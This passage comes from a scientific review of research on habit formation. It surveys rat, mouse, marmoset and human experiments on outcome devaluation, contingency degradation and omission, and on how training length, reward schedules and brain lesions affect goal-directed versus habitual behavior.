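| Garr and Delamater | Rats, every correct pair of presses rewarded | 20 sessions, up to 1,000 rewards | 60 sessions, up to 3,000 rewards | Devaluation | Sensitive at both amounts |

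There is no general number of rewards at which an action becomes a habit. For mice with one rewarded response on a 60-second interval schedule, the change came somewhere between 160 and 440 rewards. Bouton's figure of about 360 for rats falls in the same range. The mice in the study by Manusky and colleagues changed within seven sessions, each offering at most about 120 drinks. But rats have stayed sensitive to devaluation after about 1,000 rewards and, it seems, even after as many as 3,000.

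Two of these studies used omission alongside devaluation, and the others used devaluation alone. None tested true degradation after different amounts of training, so they provide no direct evidence that long training makes an animal ignore free outcomes while its action still produces them.

### Why equal amounts of training give different results

#### Schedules

The reward schedule explains some of the difference. Garr, Padovan-Hernandez and colleagues trained rats on random-ratio and fixed-ratio schedules and found that devaluing the food continued to reduce their pressing, and that the effect appeared to grow with training. They also gave rats extended training with a reward for every press, and these rats remained sensitive to devaluation by either satiety or illness. Extra presses consistently earn more food on these schedules, which may keep the link between action and outcome clear.

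But ratio schedules do not always prevent habits. Some older experiments found insensitivity after long training on them, and one ratio task produces it quickly. In *Distinct recruitment of dorsomedial and dorsolateral striatum erodes with extended training*, a lever slid into the chamber, the rat pressed it five times, and the lever retracted as the food became available. Rats trained this way soon pressed automatically and were relatively insensitive to devaluation.

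#### How predictable the reward is

Bouton thinks the decisive factor may be how well the situation predicts the reward. In the experiment with 30-second tones, the schedule happened to deliver food in only about half of the tones. Bouton and colleagues compared rats trained this way with rats that had the same total number of rewarded presses but earned at least one pellet in every tone. The rats that got food in every tone became insensitive to devaluation, and the others stayed sensitive. The result was the same with six-second tones and a much richer schedule.

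The proposed explanation is that when a signal always leads to food, an animal doesn't need to pay attention to what it is doing, so it can act without thinking of the outcome. When food comes only half the time, each tone is a little surprising, and the animal keeps paying attention. This would also explain why a habit formed quickly in the five-press task, where every appearance of the lever ended in food. However, when Bouton and colleagues used the appearance of a lever as the signal, habits formed even when food followed only half the time. They do not fully understand why, though the lever may be a more noticeable signal than the tone.

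Manusky and colleagues seem to hold the opposite view. They chose interval schedules because unpredictable reward timing should weaken the connection between a particular press and a particular drink. The two views are compatible if one is about the session as a whole and the other is about individual presses. On an interval schedule with the lever always present, a mouse can't tell which press will produce a drink, but it can rely on getting drinks during the session. A habit may form most easily when the situation reliably predicts reward and the individual response does not.

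#### Training on two actions

Giving the animal two actions also seems to prevent habits. Colwill and Rescorla reported in 1985 that rats trained at length on two actions, each with its own food, still performed an action less after its food lost value. Kosaki and Dickinson found in 2010 that after long training, rats with a single action were insensitive to devaluation, while rats that had learned two actions for two foods were still sensitive. In *The differential effects of the amount of training on sensitivity*, Bar Or and Klavir reported that the amount of training affected distinct actions differently in mice trained at length with two levers and two rewards.

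Bouton's laboratory found a possible reason by accident. Rats were trained for a long time on one action in one chamber, and near the end of that training they also had sessions on a new action in a different chamber. The first action should have become a habit, but devaluation still reduced it. It became a habit when the experimenters left out the sessions on the new action or held them after training on the first action. Switching between two tasks was apparently enough to keep the rats goal-directed.

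This makes it difficult to test how the amount of training changes the effect of true degradation. The usual degradation design has two actions and two food outcomes, and the rats in *A Closer Look at the Effects of Repeated Cocaine Exposure* also trained on a ratio schedule. Rats tend to stay goal-directed under these conditions, so even if an experimenter extended training from a few sessions to sixty before adding the free pellets, the long-trained group might never form a habit for the test to detect.

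An experimenter could avoid the problem by training a single action on an interval schedule and then comparing the effect of free pellets of the earned kind with that of free pellets of a different kind, as in Balleine and Dickinson (1998). To rule out extinction, the experimenter would have to keep the probability of reward for a response at its training level.

#### Experience of the food

In *Motivational control after extended instrumental training* (1995), Dickinson, Balleine and colleagues trained hungry rats to press for pellets, then tested them when they were less hungry. They found that the rats' experience of the food mattered more than how many times they had pressed.

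Their first study shows why such experience can affect a test. Making the rats less hungry reduced their pressing only if they had previously eaten the pellets while not hungry. A rat apparently has to learn that a pellet is worth less to it when it isn't hungry. Until then, it may keep pressing, and an observer could mistake its ignorance of the food's lower value for habit.

*Coordination of Actions and Habits in the Medial Prefrontal Cortex of Rats* uses the 1995 results to support the view that repeating a response does not in itself produce a habit. Long training may instead reduce the correlation the animal perceives between how much it responds and how much food it gets. A rat that presses at a steady rate for many sessions rarely sees what happens when it presses more or less. Training time would then matter only because behavior tends to become more uniform with training.

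### How a habit can become goal-directed again

Bouton reviews several experiments in which a habit became sensitive to devaluation again without the animal relearning anything about its action. This suggests that long training does not erase what the animal knew about the action, since it would then have to relearn this before the habit could end.

In one experiment, rats trained with grain or sugar pellets until pressing a lever became a habit. Half of them then had a single session in which the lever produced the other kind of pellet. When the experimenters later made the original pellet unpleasant, these rats pressed less, while the other rats pressed as before. In another experiment, the experimenters made the pellet unpleasant first. Just before the test, they unexpectedly gave some of the rats a different food in their home cages for half an hour. This made their pressing depend on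 the value of the original pellet.

Changing the surroundings had a similar effect. Rats learned to press in one chamber and then had long training in a second one that looked, smelled and felt different. The same rats' pressing was habitual (insensitive to devaluation) in the second chamber but goal-directed (sensitive to devaluation) in the first, and also in a third chamber where they had never pressed before.

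Bouton concludes that habit learning suppresses goal-directed control in a particular situation but leaves the underlying knowledge intact. Perez and Dickinson assume in their model that a habit replaces that knowledge, which would make these results hard to explain. The silencing experiment by Manusky and colleagues supports Bouton on this point.

Giving animals free food or drink just before a test does not always restore goal-directed control. Both mouse studies did this to devalue the reward, and the overtrained mice remained insensitive, perhaps because the free food or drink did not surprise them. Manusky and colleagues, for instance, had let their mice drink both flavors freely before training began, and had given them a week of access to the flavor they would not be earning.

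These results raise a problem for contingency degradation, because the procedure involves giving animals unexpected free food. Bouton's laboratory investigated why training on a second action had prevented a habit, and found that free pellets in the other chamber, with nothing for the rat to do, had the same effect. If free pellets also have this effect in the training chamber, they would make a rat with a habit goal-directed again during the degradation sessions. The rat would then learn that pressing no longer made a difference and slow down, and the experimenter would wrongly conclude that it had never formed a habit.

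This problem may affect omission tests less, because an animal that keeps responding receives few free pellets. In Bouton's experiments the free food came in a different chamber or was of a different kind, so it is uncertain whether the usual pellets in the usual chamber would have the same effect. An experimenter could check by giving overtrained rats a few sessions of free pellets and then a devaluation test. If these rats were sensitive to devaluation and similar rats given no free pellets were not, the degradation procedure would be changing what it is meant to measure.

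## Brain lesion and inactivation experiments

Researchers have damaged or silenced parts of the brain to answer two questions that they couldn't answer from response rates alone. The first is whether long training erases what an animal knew about its action or only stops that knowledge from controlling its behavior. The second is whether degradation and devaluation measure the same ability.

A lesion is permanent damage, which experimenters usually cause by injecting a toxin that kills nerve cells. An inactivation uses a drug such as muscimol to quiet the cells for about the length of a session. The timing affects what a result can show, because a lesion made before training may change how the animal learns the action, forms a habit or behaves in the test, while an inactivation just before one session does not affect the earlier training.

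### Whether long training erases what the animal knew

In *Inactivation of dorsolateral striatum enhances sensitivity to changes in the action–outcome contingency*, Yin, Knowlton and Balleine (2006) trained rats for ten days to press a lever for sucrose on interval schedules, until they pressed at a high and stable rate. Some rats then had an omission session, in which pressing delayed the sucrose. The others were "yoked" to them, receiving sucrose in the same amount and pattern regardless of their own pressing. Before the session, half the rats in each group received muscimol in the dorsolateral striatum, and the other half received an inactive fluid. The next day, all the rats took a probe test without muscimol or sucrose.

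The omission session made no difference to pressing in the probe among rats given the inactive fluid, but among those given muscimol, the omission rats pressed less than the yoked rats. The striatum was working normally again by the probe, so the effect must have carried over from the day before. Manusky and colleagues found a similar effect in mice, but they gave their silencing drug before the probe as well, so their result does not show that the effect outlasts the drug.

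Restored sensitivity to omission is weak evidence that the rats still knew what the lever used to do. A rat that had lost this knowledge entirely could have learned in one session that sucrose came when it left the lever alone. The result suggests only that ten days of training had not destroyed the rats' ability to learn about the lever, and that activity in the dorsolateral striatum had been interfering with that learning.

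Even this conclusion is uncertain, because muscimol may have sped up the loss of the habit. Under omission, a press never earns sucrose, whereas a yoked rat sometimes gets sucrose by chance just after pressing. *Selective lesions of the dorsomedial striatum impair serial spatial reversal learning* reports that rats with dorsolateral damage stopped pressing much faster than normal in ordinary extinction, perhaps because they reacted more strongly to the missing reward. The drug may also improve learning in general. Bergstrom, Lipkin and colleagues (2018), in *Dorsolateral Striatum Engagement Interferes with Early Discrimination Learning*, found that silencing the region helped animals early in learning, before any overtraining. However, silencing it did not help Manusky and colleagues' briefly trained mice perform better under omission, though those mice were already adjusting well.

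Devaluation tests are more informative here because the animal receives no outcomes from which it could relearn what its action does. Yin, Knowlton and Balleine (2004), in *Lesions of dorsolateral striatum preserve outcome expectancy but disrupt habit formation*, used interval training that normally makes rats insensitive to devaluation, but rats with dorsolateral striatum lesions stayed sensitive. *Coordination of Actions and Habits in the Medial Prefrontal Cortex of Rats* reports that rats with lesions of the infralimbic cortex, in the lower part of the medial prefrontal cortex, were also sensitive to devaluation after both limited and extended training. It concludes that the infralimbic cortex lets extended training override goal-directed control.

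But in both experiments the rats were lesioned before training, so they may never have formed a habit that could override anything. Manusky and colleagues provide better evidence because they silenced the striatum only after the habit had formed. Together with Bouton's behavioral results, this favors the view that habit overrides goal-directed control rather than erasing it, at least after a week or so of training.

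None of these experiments shows where the brain stores a habit. Damage to either the infralimbic cortex or the dorsolateral striatum can keep an animal goal-directed, so this effect alone can't identify where the habit is stored. A region might instead help the animal retrieve a habit stored elsewhere, or help determine whether habit or goal-directed control guides its behavior. The dorsolateral striatum may also not be specific to habits. *A role for the dorsolateral striatum in prospective action control* (Crego, Amaya and colleagues, 2024) points out that an animal can also persist because it is planning ahead, and argues that the region contributes to such planning too.

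#### A test with free pellets after more training

Most of this evidence comes from omission and devaluation tests. In *Bidirectional coordination of actions and habits by TrkB in mice*, Pitts, Li and Gourley (2018) instead used free pellets and varied the amount of training. Before training, they gave some mice a virus that interfered with TrkB in one part of the striatum. TrkB is a receptor that helps nerve connections change. All the mice then learned to poke their noses into two holes for food, earning up to 210 pellets at each hole over seven sessions. On the first test day, one hole produced pellets. On the second, the other hole produced nothing, while pellets arrived free at the previous day's rate.

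Control mice poked less when the pellets were free, but not after four more training sessions with up to 120 pellets per hole. Mice with the virus in the dorsolateral striatum still poked less after the extra training, while those with it in the neighboring dorsomedial striatum had not poked less even in the first test. The groups had only six to eight mice, but the results fit the usual view that the dorsomedial part supports goal-directed action and the dorsolateral part supports habit. They also show that extra training can make mice insensitive to free food. However, poking earned nothing while the free pellets were being delivered, so the control mice's earlier decline could partly have been extinction.

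### Free outcomes and omission after prefrontal damage

Balleine and Dickinson (1998) damaged rats' prelimbic cortex, just above the infralimbic cortex, and gave the rats both standard tests. The damaged rats did not respond selectively to devaluation. When one of their two outcomes was also delivered free, they performed both actions less often, which Balleine and Dickinson counted as insensitivity to the contingency. Schreiner, Renteria and Gremel review this experiment and later ones in *Fractionating the all-or-nothing definition of goal-directed and habitual decision-making*.

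Free food affected both actions in the damaged rats, not only the action that had lost its purpose. Habit would not explain this, since a habitual rat should keep performing both actions. Corbit and Balleine tried again in 2003 and found a different pattern. Their rats with prelimbic damage pressed more on the degraded lever while free food was arriving, then pressed about equally on both levers in a later test without food. These rats also responded normally to devaluation if pressing still delivered the unwanted food during the test. Corbit and Balleine concluded that the rats had learned which action produced which outcome but had trouble holding this in mind when the outcome was absent.

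Coutureau, Esclassan and colleagues (2012), in *The Role of the Rat Medial Prefrontal Cortex in Adapting to Changes*, compared free food with omission. They damaged both the prelimbic and infralimbic cortex in some rats, then trained all the rats on interval schedules, where each earned up to 250 pellets. By the end of training, rats with and without the damage pressed about 13 to 16 times a minute. Half of each group then had an omission session with a 20-second delay, and the other half were yoked to them.

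| Rats | Number in each condition | Omission | Food independent of pressing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 8 | Slowed down | Slowed down |
| Prefrontal damage | 6 | Slowed down | No reliable decline |

The damaged rats in the yoked condition still pressed unusually often in a test without food the next day. Poor timing does not seem to explain this, because damaged rats adapted as well as the others in a second experiment, where Coutureau and colleagues gradually lengthened the delay between a press and its pellet to as much as eight seconds. The researchers concluded that the damaged rats responded abnormally to the balance between food that depends on an action and food that doesn't.

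Alternatively, chance pairings of presses and pellets may have kept the rats pressing. Under omission, a pellet never comes within 20 seconds of a press, but a yoked rat may get one almost immediately afterwards, which could sustain a habit. However, the lesions included the infralimbic cortex, and damage there normally keeps rats goal-directed, so it would be odd if the lesions had made these rats more habitual.

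These results show that an animal can pass an omission test and fail a test with free food. They also complicate the comparison Yin and colleagues made in 2006, because Coutureau's undamaged rats slowed equally under omission and yoked food. Equal pressing in those two conditions therefore does not in itself prove insensitivity. However, Yin and colleagues describe their rats' pressing as compulsive, which implies that both groups continued at a high rate.

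### Failure to learn the changed contingency

An animal can also keep performing an action because it can't learn that the action no longer affects the reward. MacLaren, Wilson and Winn (2013) studied the pedunculopontine nucleus, a brainstem structure that sends signals to dopamine cells, in *Updating of action–outcome associations is prevented by inactivation of the posterior pedunculopontine*. Rats learned to press a lever that delivered a food pellet for one press in twenty. Some then continued on that schedule. The rest had a 1-in-34 chance of receiving a pellet each second, whether or not they pressed. That comes to about 35 pellets in a 20-minute session, roughly what the other rats earned.

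The rats had three such sessions, each after an infusion of muscimol or saline into the nucleus. Each of the four groups had seven or eight rats. Saline rats given free pellets pressed less in the third session than in the first (*p* = 0.008), while muscimol rats given free pellets did not reliably slow down. Muscimol rats that still had to earn their food pressed about as much as saline rats did, so the drug had not left them unable to press or uninterested in pellets.

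MacLaren and colleagues then tested all the rats without drugs or food. Saline rats that had received free pellets pressed less than those that had earned them, but the muscimol groups showed no such difference (*p* = 0.906). The muscimol rats had apparently not learned the new contingency. If the drug had only kept them from acting on what they had learned, they should have slowed down once it was gone. They might instead have learned the contingency in a form they could recall only under the drug, though Yin and colleagues' rats did carry learning over from a muscimol session to a drug-free one.

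These rats had taken about 11 sessions to meet the training standard on a ratio schedule, which tends to keep rats goal-directed. They probably persisted because they still believed that pressing brought food, although MacLaren and colleagues ran no devaluation test to confirm this. MacLaren and colleagues suggest that the nucleus sends dopamine cells information about rewards, and that these cells signal when a reward differs from what the animal expected. If so, the rats would need the nucleus to revise their knowledge of the lever, even if that knowledge was stored elsewhere.

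#### Marmosets

The marmoset study *Controlling one's world* separated learning about an action from responding to a later change. The experimenters first confirmed that the animals touched the screen less when free juice matched the juice they were earning. They then silenced five parts of the prefrontal cortex, one at a time, and part of the caudate nucleus, which corresponds roughly to the dorsomedial striatum in rodents. The contingency in these sessions was weaker but still positive. For example, a touch earned juice with probability 0.1 and free juice came with probability 0.067.

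When the experimenters silenced area 24, near the front of the cingulate cortex, the marmosets no longer slowed down in degraded sessions but responded as usual in the comparison sessions. Silencing the part of the caudate that receives fibers from area 24 also removed the difference between the two kinds of session. Silencing area 11, in the orbitofrontal cortex just above the eyes, made the difference larger, because the marmosets responded more in the comparison sessions. Silencing the other three prefrontal areas had no effect. Each result came from only three or four animals, although most received repeated infusions and served as their own controls.

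An earlier study, *Role of the Perigenual Anterior Cingulate and Orbitofrontal Cortex in Contingency Learning*, found that marmosets became insensitive to degradation after permanent damage to either the orbitofrontal cortex or a region that *Controlling one's world* classes as area 32. Yet temporarily silencing area 32 in trained marmosets had no such effect. *Controlling one's world* proposes that marmosets need area 32 to learn what their actions do, and area 24 to respond when this changes. According to Schreiner and colleagues, rats show a similar pattern on devaluation tests, needing the prelimbic cortex while learning a goal-directed action but not while performing it later.

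A difference between the tasks may explain the opposite orbitofrontal results. The two images on the screen differed in the earlier study, so each could signal its own juice, but they were identical in the later one. Rodent results on this region also conflict. *Inhibition of noradrenergic signalling in rodent orbitofrontal cortex impairs the updating* cites experiments in which interfering with the region impaired adaptation to a changed contingency, and one in which sensitivity to the change survived, at least at first. When Pitts and colleagues used their virus there, mice failed the first test with free pellets but passed after two more sessions, so a single early test would have made a delay look like a permanent loss.

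### Interventions that affect one test and spare the other

Balleine and Dickinson found in 1998 that damage to the insular cortex, which processes taste, impaired rats' response to devaluation but not to degradation. This suggests that degradation is not simply a harder version of devaluation. If it were, animals that failed devaluation should fail degradation too. Other interventions impair the response to degradation but not to devaluation. The table gives results from a review by Schreiner and colleagues.

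| Region affected in rats | Devaluation | Degradation |
|---|---|---|
| Insular cortex | Impaired | Spared |
| Entorhinal cortex, next to the hippocampus | Spared | Impaired |
| Parafascicular thalamus | Spared | Impaired |
| Dopamine fibers in the prelimbic cortex, food devalued by illness | Spared | Impaired |
| Dopamine fibers in the prelimbic cortex, food devalued by satiety | Impaired | Impaired |
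| Dorsomedial striatum | Impaired | Impaired |

The degradation and devaluation tests therefore depend on partly different abilities, and only degradation requires the animal to learn something new about its action. Both depend on the animal knowing what its action produces, which may be why damage to the dorsomedial striatum affects both. Some reports of spared sensitivity to devaluation may be weaker evidence than they seem, because of the problem with separate levers that Crimmins and colleagues addressed.

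The method of devaluation may matter as well. Naneix, Marchand and colleagues, in *A role for medial prefrontal dopaminergic innervation*, paired the food with illness and found that the loss of dopamine fibers affected only the degradation test. Lex and Hauber (2010) let rats eat their fill and found that the loss affected both tests. Schreiner and colleagues suggest that these fibers help an animal use a change in its hunger but not a learned aversion. The evidence for this is weak because it comes from two laboratories, whose experiments could also have differed in other details.

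Evidence on which part of the hippocampus matters is still changing. Schreiner and colleagues list the dorsal part among the regions that animals need to respond to contingency degradation but not to outcome devaluation. But *A hippocampo-cortical pathway detects changes in the validity of an action* (2024) reports that inhibiting the ventral part weakened sensitivity to degradation, while inhibiting the dorsal part did not. According to *Complementary roles of dorsal and ventral hippocampus in the flexible adaptation*, the ventral part adjusts behavior when a contingency changes, and the dorsal part consolidates what the animal has learned. If so, the effect of dorsal damage could depend on whether the animal has to remember the new contingency from one day to the next.

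Schreiner and colleagues conclude that researchers should stop treating behavior as either wholly goal-directed or wholly habitual. Most experiments use only one of the tests and count a failure as habit. By that standard, rats with insular damage would count as habitual on a devaluation test but goal-directed on a degradation test. Schreiner and colleagues also cite the 1998 omission experiment by Dickinson and colleagues, in which devaluing the food did not change rats' sensitivity to the omission rule. Evidently, an animal can learn what its action does and respond to that knowledge regardless of how much it wants the outcome.

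They keep the distinction. Long training, interval schedules and damage to the dorsomedial striatum all tend to make animals less sensitive on both tests, which suggests that the tests have something in common. They advise researchers to report which change the animal failed to respond to, and then to find out why.

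## Laboratory experiments with healthy people

Free food makes rodents press a lever less, and in some experiments long training removes that effect. Researchers have reproduced the effect in people without much difficulty, but they have mostly failed to show that long training removes it.

### How people respond to free outcomes

In *Instrumental judgment and performance under variations in action-outcome contingency and contiguity* (Shanks and Dickinson, 1991), people could press a space bar, and a triangle on a computer screen sometimes lit up. Each problem lasted two minutes, divided into one-second intervals as in Hammond's experiments. In three of the four problems, the triangle lit up with probability 0.875 in a second with a press, and with probability 0.125, 0.5 or 0.875, depending on the problem, in a second without one. In the fourth, both probabilities were 0.125.

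Sixteen people pressed a key to score points. They gained three points for each flash and lost one for each press, so pressing a useless key wasted points as well as effort. Each additional second in which a person pressed changed their expected score by 3 × ΔP − 1 points, so pressing raised the expected score only if ΔP was above one third.

| P(flash, given a press) | P(flash, given no press) | ΔP | Expected points if the person presses every second | Expected points if the person never presses |
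|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.875 | 0.125 | 0.75 | 195 | 45 |
| 0.875 | 0.5 | 0.375 | 195 | 180 |
| 0.875 | 0.875 | 0 | 195 | 315 |
| 0.125 | 0.125 | 0 | −75 | 45 |

People pressed significantly less when ΔP was 0.375 than when it was 0.75. The further drop at zero was not statistically significant. Someone who knew the probabilities would have pressed every second in the first two problems and never in the others, but two minutes gave participants little time to learn that a press gained an eighth of a point on average.

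Twelve other people rated, on a scale from 0 to 100, how far pressing caused the flashes, and their ratings fell in much the same way. Shanks and Dickinson used separate groups because asking people to judge a cause may lead them to base their pressing on that judgment when they otherwise would not. The agreement between the groups is only a correlation, but it fits the view that people press because of what they believe pressing does.

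The people who gave ratings did not reliably change how often they pressed between problems. They averaged 25.7 presses a minute when ΔP was 0.75, 16.0 when it was 0.375, and 15.5 and 22.8 in the two problems where it was zero. They had no points to lose, and they had to press a key some of the time to find out what it did. A person who keeps pressing a key that has no effect may therefore be testing it.

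### Three days of training and an omission test

Nobody in that experiment practiced for more than a few minutes. Molinero and colleagues trained students over three consecutive days to test whether long practice would make them insensitive. They registered their plans for all three experiments before collecting data.

The students saw one shape at a time for two minutes, and each shape had its own key. During training, they had a 0.6 probability of earning coins in each second in which they pressed the key, and earned nothing in seconds when they didn't. One shape appeared in 24 training blocks and another in six. In the first and third experiments, an additional shape appeared only on the first day, in two training blocks and two test blocks, to check that people could adapt after brief practice.

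In the test described earlier, people still got coins with probability 0.6 in each second they pressed, but with probability 0.9 in each second they didn't. It counts as an omission test here. Because presses were still rewarded, a habit would not have faded for lack of reward, so a quick drop in pressing is good evidence that people had learned the new rule and were using it.

The table gives the share of seconds in which people pressed. The last column gives a Bayes factor, where 7 means that the data are seven times as likely if extra training has no effect as they are if it makes people more persistent.

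| Experiment | People | Key with 6 training blocks: training, then test | Key with 24 training blocks: training, then test | *p* for an effect of training | Bayes factor for no effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 0.88, then 0.36 | 0.90, then 0.38 | 0.53 | 7.1 |
| 2 | 57 | 0.88, then 0.63 | 0.92, then 0.62 | 0.43 | 6.3 |
| 3 | 147 | 0.91, then 0.38 | 0.91, then 0.40 | 0.096 | 2.6 |

Extra training made no reliable difference in any of the experiments, though the first hinted at one. Each person took four test blocks on the third day, and the early blocks could have taught them what to expect in the later ones, so Molinero and colleagues also analyzed the first block alone. The 23 people who began with the more practiced key seemed somewhat more persistent than the 27 who began with the other (*p* = 0.062). The third experiment was large enough to have an 80% chance of detecting an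 effect of that size, but it did not reproduce the difference (*p* = 0.38).

People still pressed in a third to two thirds of the test seconds, and those who pressed most tended to rate the key as still producing coins. Molinero and colleagues conclude that these people had not noticed the change and were pressing to earn coins, not out of habit. The problem Scott raised about fast rats applies here too. Someone who pressed in 92% of the seconds, the average for the more practiced key in the second experiment, had only about ten seconds per block in which free coins could arrive.

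People also lost little by continuing to press. Someone who pressed in 38% of the seconds could expect about 94 rewards per block, compared with 108 for someone who never pressed, and only the highest scorers won any money.

Molinero and colleagues chose a negative contingency because a person who loses nothing by pressing has no reason to stop while ΔP is still positive. Charging for each press, as Shanks and Dickinson did, would also give people a reason to stop when ΔP is zero, so an experimenter could run a true degradation test after long training.

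*Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab* (Nebe, Kretzschmar and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to such a test. It extended training to four days on a task adapted from one in which positive, zero and negative contingencies alternate. According to Molinero and colleagues, people were no less sensitive to changes in contingency in the last session than in the first. The frequent changes may have kept people attentive, so this is weaker evidence than the three experiments with stable training.

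### Devaluation after short and long training

Researchers have tried outcome devaluation more often, and for years they based their hopes on one experiment. Tricomi, Balleine and O'Doherty (2009) had 31 people press keys for two snacks while lying in a brain scanner, then had them eat one of the snacks until they no longer wanted it. People with one day of training then pressed less for that snack, while people with three days of training were less sensitive to its loss of value.

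de Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018), in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, reported five attempts to produce such an effect. In the first two, people pressed a pedal to avoid a shock or a loud noise on one side of the body, and the experimenters then disconnected the electrode or removed the earpiece on that side. In the third, people earned different coins and then learned that some of them now cost points. The last two closely followed the 2009 snack experiment, but outside a scanner.

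| Outcome | People | Shorter training | Longer training | Bayes factor for no effect of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding shocks | 74 | 2 trials per signal | 33 trials per signal | 1.8 |
| Avoiding noise | 72 | 4 trials per signal | 48 or 96 trials per signal | 0.7 |
| Coins | 43 | 32 trials per signal | 160 trials per signal | 4.0 |
| Snacks, New York | 64 | 1,897 presses on average | 8,642 presses on average | 4.0 |
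| Snacks, Amsterdam | 51 | 2,105 presses on average | 11,407 presses on average | 3.7 |

People responded less for the devalued outcome in every experiment, and longer training did not reliably change this. The two avoidance experiments provide little evidence either way because their Bayes factors were near 1, which favors neither hypothesis. In the noise experiment, the group with 48 trials seemed less sensitive than the group with four, but the group with 96 did not, as it should have if training were building a habit. The other three experiments provide moderate evidence that the extra training had no effect.

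Four laboratories then repeated the snack experiment with 306 people. Pool, Gera and colleagues (2022), in *Determining the effects of training duration on the behavioral expression of habitual control*, found that devaluation reduced pressing in all five samples and that the length of training had no reliable effect in any of them. When they combined their results with those from 2009 and 2018, the average effect of devaluation was slightly smaller after three days of training than after one (0.41 against 0.54 standard deviations), but the difference could easily be chance (*p* = 0.23).

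Pool and colleagues then ran two unplanned analyses. A statistical model sorted people into 94 who changed their pressing after devaluation and 212 who changed it little or not at all. The second group made up 68% of those with one day of training and 71% of those with three. Pool and colleagues suggest that the task may produce habits so quickly that most people already have one after a day, leaving little for further training to add.

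Pool and colleagues also had questionnaires from 199 people. Longer training reduced sensitivity to devaluation among those who reported little affective stress (worry, anxiety and isolation), but not among those who reported a lot, apparently because they were insensitive from the start. Pool and colleagues think this could explain the 2009 result, since people who volunteer for scanner experiments tend to be less anxious. De Wit and colleagues had proposed nearly the reverse, that the noise and stress of the scanner sped up habit formation. Neither idea fits well with a later experiment by Gera and colleagues, who repeated the task in a scanner and again found no effect of training.

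#### Whether the insensitive people had habits

*Habits Need Time*, a 2025 preprint, offers a simpler explanation for why some people kept pressing. They may still have valued the snack, because they did not have to eat what they earned during the test and might want it later. The published version, *The evaluation of devaluation* (Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2026), adds that some people may have stopped eating early for fear of being judged.

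To avoid these problems, Vázquez-Millán and colleagues replaced the snacks with pictures of diamonds and gold bars that were worth money. After training, they told people that one of these would now reduce their earnings. The 55 people with one day of training and the 52 with three did not reliably differ in how much they adjusted to this change (*p* = 0.166). This time 66% of people fell into the more sensitive group, with a higher share after three days of training (77%) than after one (56%). If habits had reached their limit after one day, most people should have been insensitive after either amount of training.

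People who still rated the devalued outcome as pleasant changed their pressing less. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues found the same pattern when they reanalyzed the data from Pool and colleagues and from the later scanner experiment. The correlations are modest (0.20 to 0.32), so weak devaluation accounts for only part of the variation in pressing. The switch to money also changed more than the strength of the devaluation. An on-screen announcement that gold now costs money makes it much clearer what to do than a full stomach does, and this could have helped people hold back a habit.

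Given how little training people had, their account is still more likely than a habit formed in one day. The snack task made a reward available about every ten seconds, so a person with one day of training earned only about 30 rewards on each key. Mice in the experiments by Paget-Blanc and colleagues were still flexible after as many as 160 rewards. The link with affective stress also did not reappear in the money experiment, although the questionnaire items grouped somewhat differently there. That link came from an unplanned analysis, and for now affective stress is only a possible cause.

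### Whether people had enough training

Three days may be too short for a person to form a habit that shows up in these tests. The training looks extensive when measured in presses, but less so when measured in rewards. In the New York snack experiment, people spent a little under five minutes of each session pressing for food, so 12 sessions would have earned them about 350 rewards, or around 170 for each key. The figure for each key is near the lower end of the range in which mice became insensitive, and half of Bouton's estimate for rats.

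The students tested by Molinero and colleagues received far more rewards. At their usual rate of pressing, they would have earned about 1,500 on the more practiced key before its first test on the third day, and about 320 on the other key. Too few rewards could therefore explain the failures with snacks, but is a poor explanation for the failure with coins.

The number of days may matter more than the number of rewards in forming a habit. De Wit and colleagues cite a diary study in which people took 66 days on average to form a new everyday habit, with a range of 18 to 254. Someone who does something once a day repeats it only 66 times in 66 days, far fewer than the number of key presses a laboratory participant makes in an hour.

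*Experimental habit formation using smartphone applications* reports five pilot experiments, with 177 people, that tried to take training into daily life. People who had extended training on a phone task became better at doing it alongside a second task, which suggests that it took less attention. The tests of inflexibility and devaluation gave no conclusive evidence of habit. In Amsterdam, de Wit and colleagues found something similar. People with three days of training agreed more strongly that they had pressed without having to consciously remember to, but they were still sensitive to devaluation. The behavior of Garr and Delamater's rats also became more automatic with practice while remaining sensitive to the value of the food. Longer training might still make people insensitive to devaluation, but there is little sign of this starting to happen.

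### Reasoning about the task

Another possibility is that people do form habits in these experiments but can easily override them. If so, the habits should appear when people have too little time to think.

There is some evidence that practice makes healthy people respond habitually when they have little time. Hardwick, Forrence and colleagues (2019) trained people extensively to press certain keys for certain signals, then changed some of the pairings. People often pressed the old key when they had only 0.3 to 0.6 seconds to prepare, but not when they had longer. Luque, Molinero and colleagues (2020) instead measured how much people slowed down when devaluing the better reward gave them a reason to switch responses. Switching was slower after three days of practice when people had half a second to respond, but this effect vanished when they had four seconds. *The neural basis of habit formation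 measured in goal-directed response switching* uses a similar task, in which people choose which of two aliens to feed and one choice gives a much larger reward until it is devalued.

According to *Assessing the Validity Evidence for Habit Measures Based on Time Pressure*, these are the only two laboratory tasks in which habits have grown with training, and it is still uncertain whether the tasks measure habit. *Does time pressure reveal habits?* reports that a devaluation task and a task with changed pairings gave different results.

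Oh and Collins (2025), in *Computational insights from a novel habit induction protocol*, looked for the same effect without a strict deadline. People learned which keys moved a figure through a maze, over either 200 or 600 trials. They then learned a second version in which two keys had swapped roles. In the test, the versions alternated, and people had three seconds to press as often as they liked. Oh and Collins subtracted mistakes that fitted the newer version from mistakes that fitted the older one. The difference was higher after 600 trials than after 200 for responses made between half a second and one second (*p* = 0.009), but not for those made in the last half second.

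The result fits the idea that people catch and correct a habitual response. But most of the difference came from the longer-trained people making fewer mistakes in the version they had practiced. A habit should lead them to make more old mistakes in the new version, but they did not reliably do so (*p* = 0.154). Oh and Collins also excluded about half of their participants, mainly for inattention or pressing keys indiscriminately.

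A short deadline does not always reveal a habit. De Wit and colleagues showed each signal for one second in their coin test and for 0.8 seconds in an extra snack test, and training still made no difference. These tests only required people to hold back a response, and Molinero and colleagues cite work by Du and Haith suggesting that people control this more easily than they control which response to make. Rodents in omission tests also only have to hold back, so this explains the difference between species only if people are better at this than rodents. The results with changed pairings show that an old response comes to mind quickly, but not that people would keep making it after it stopped being useful. Molinero and colleagues suggest adding time limits or bonuses for speed to a degradation test, which would test this more directly.

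### Instructions that draw attention to the action

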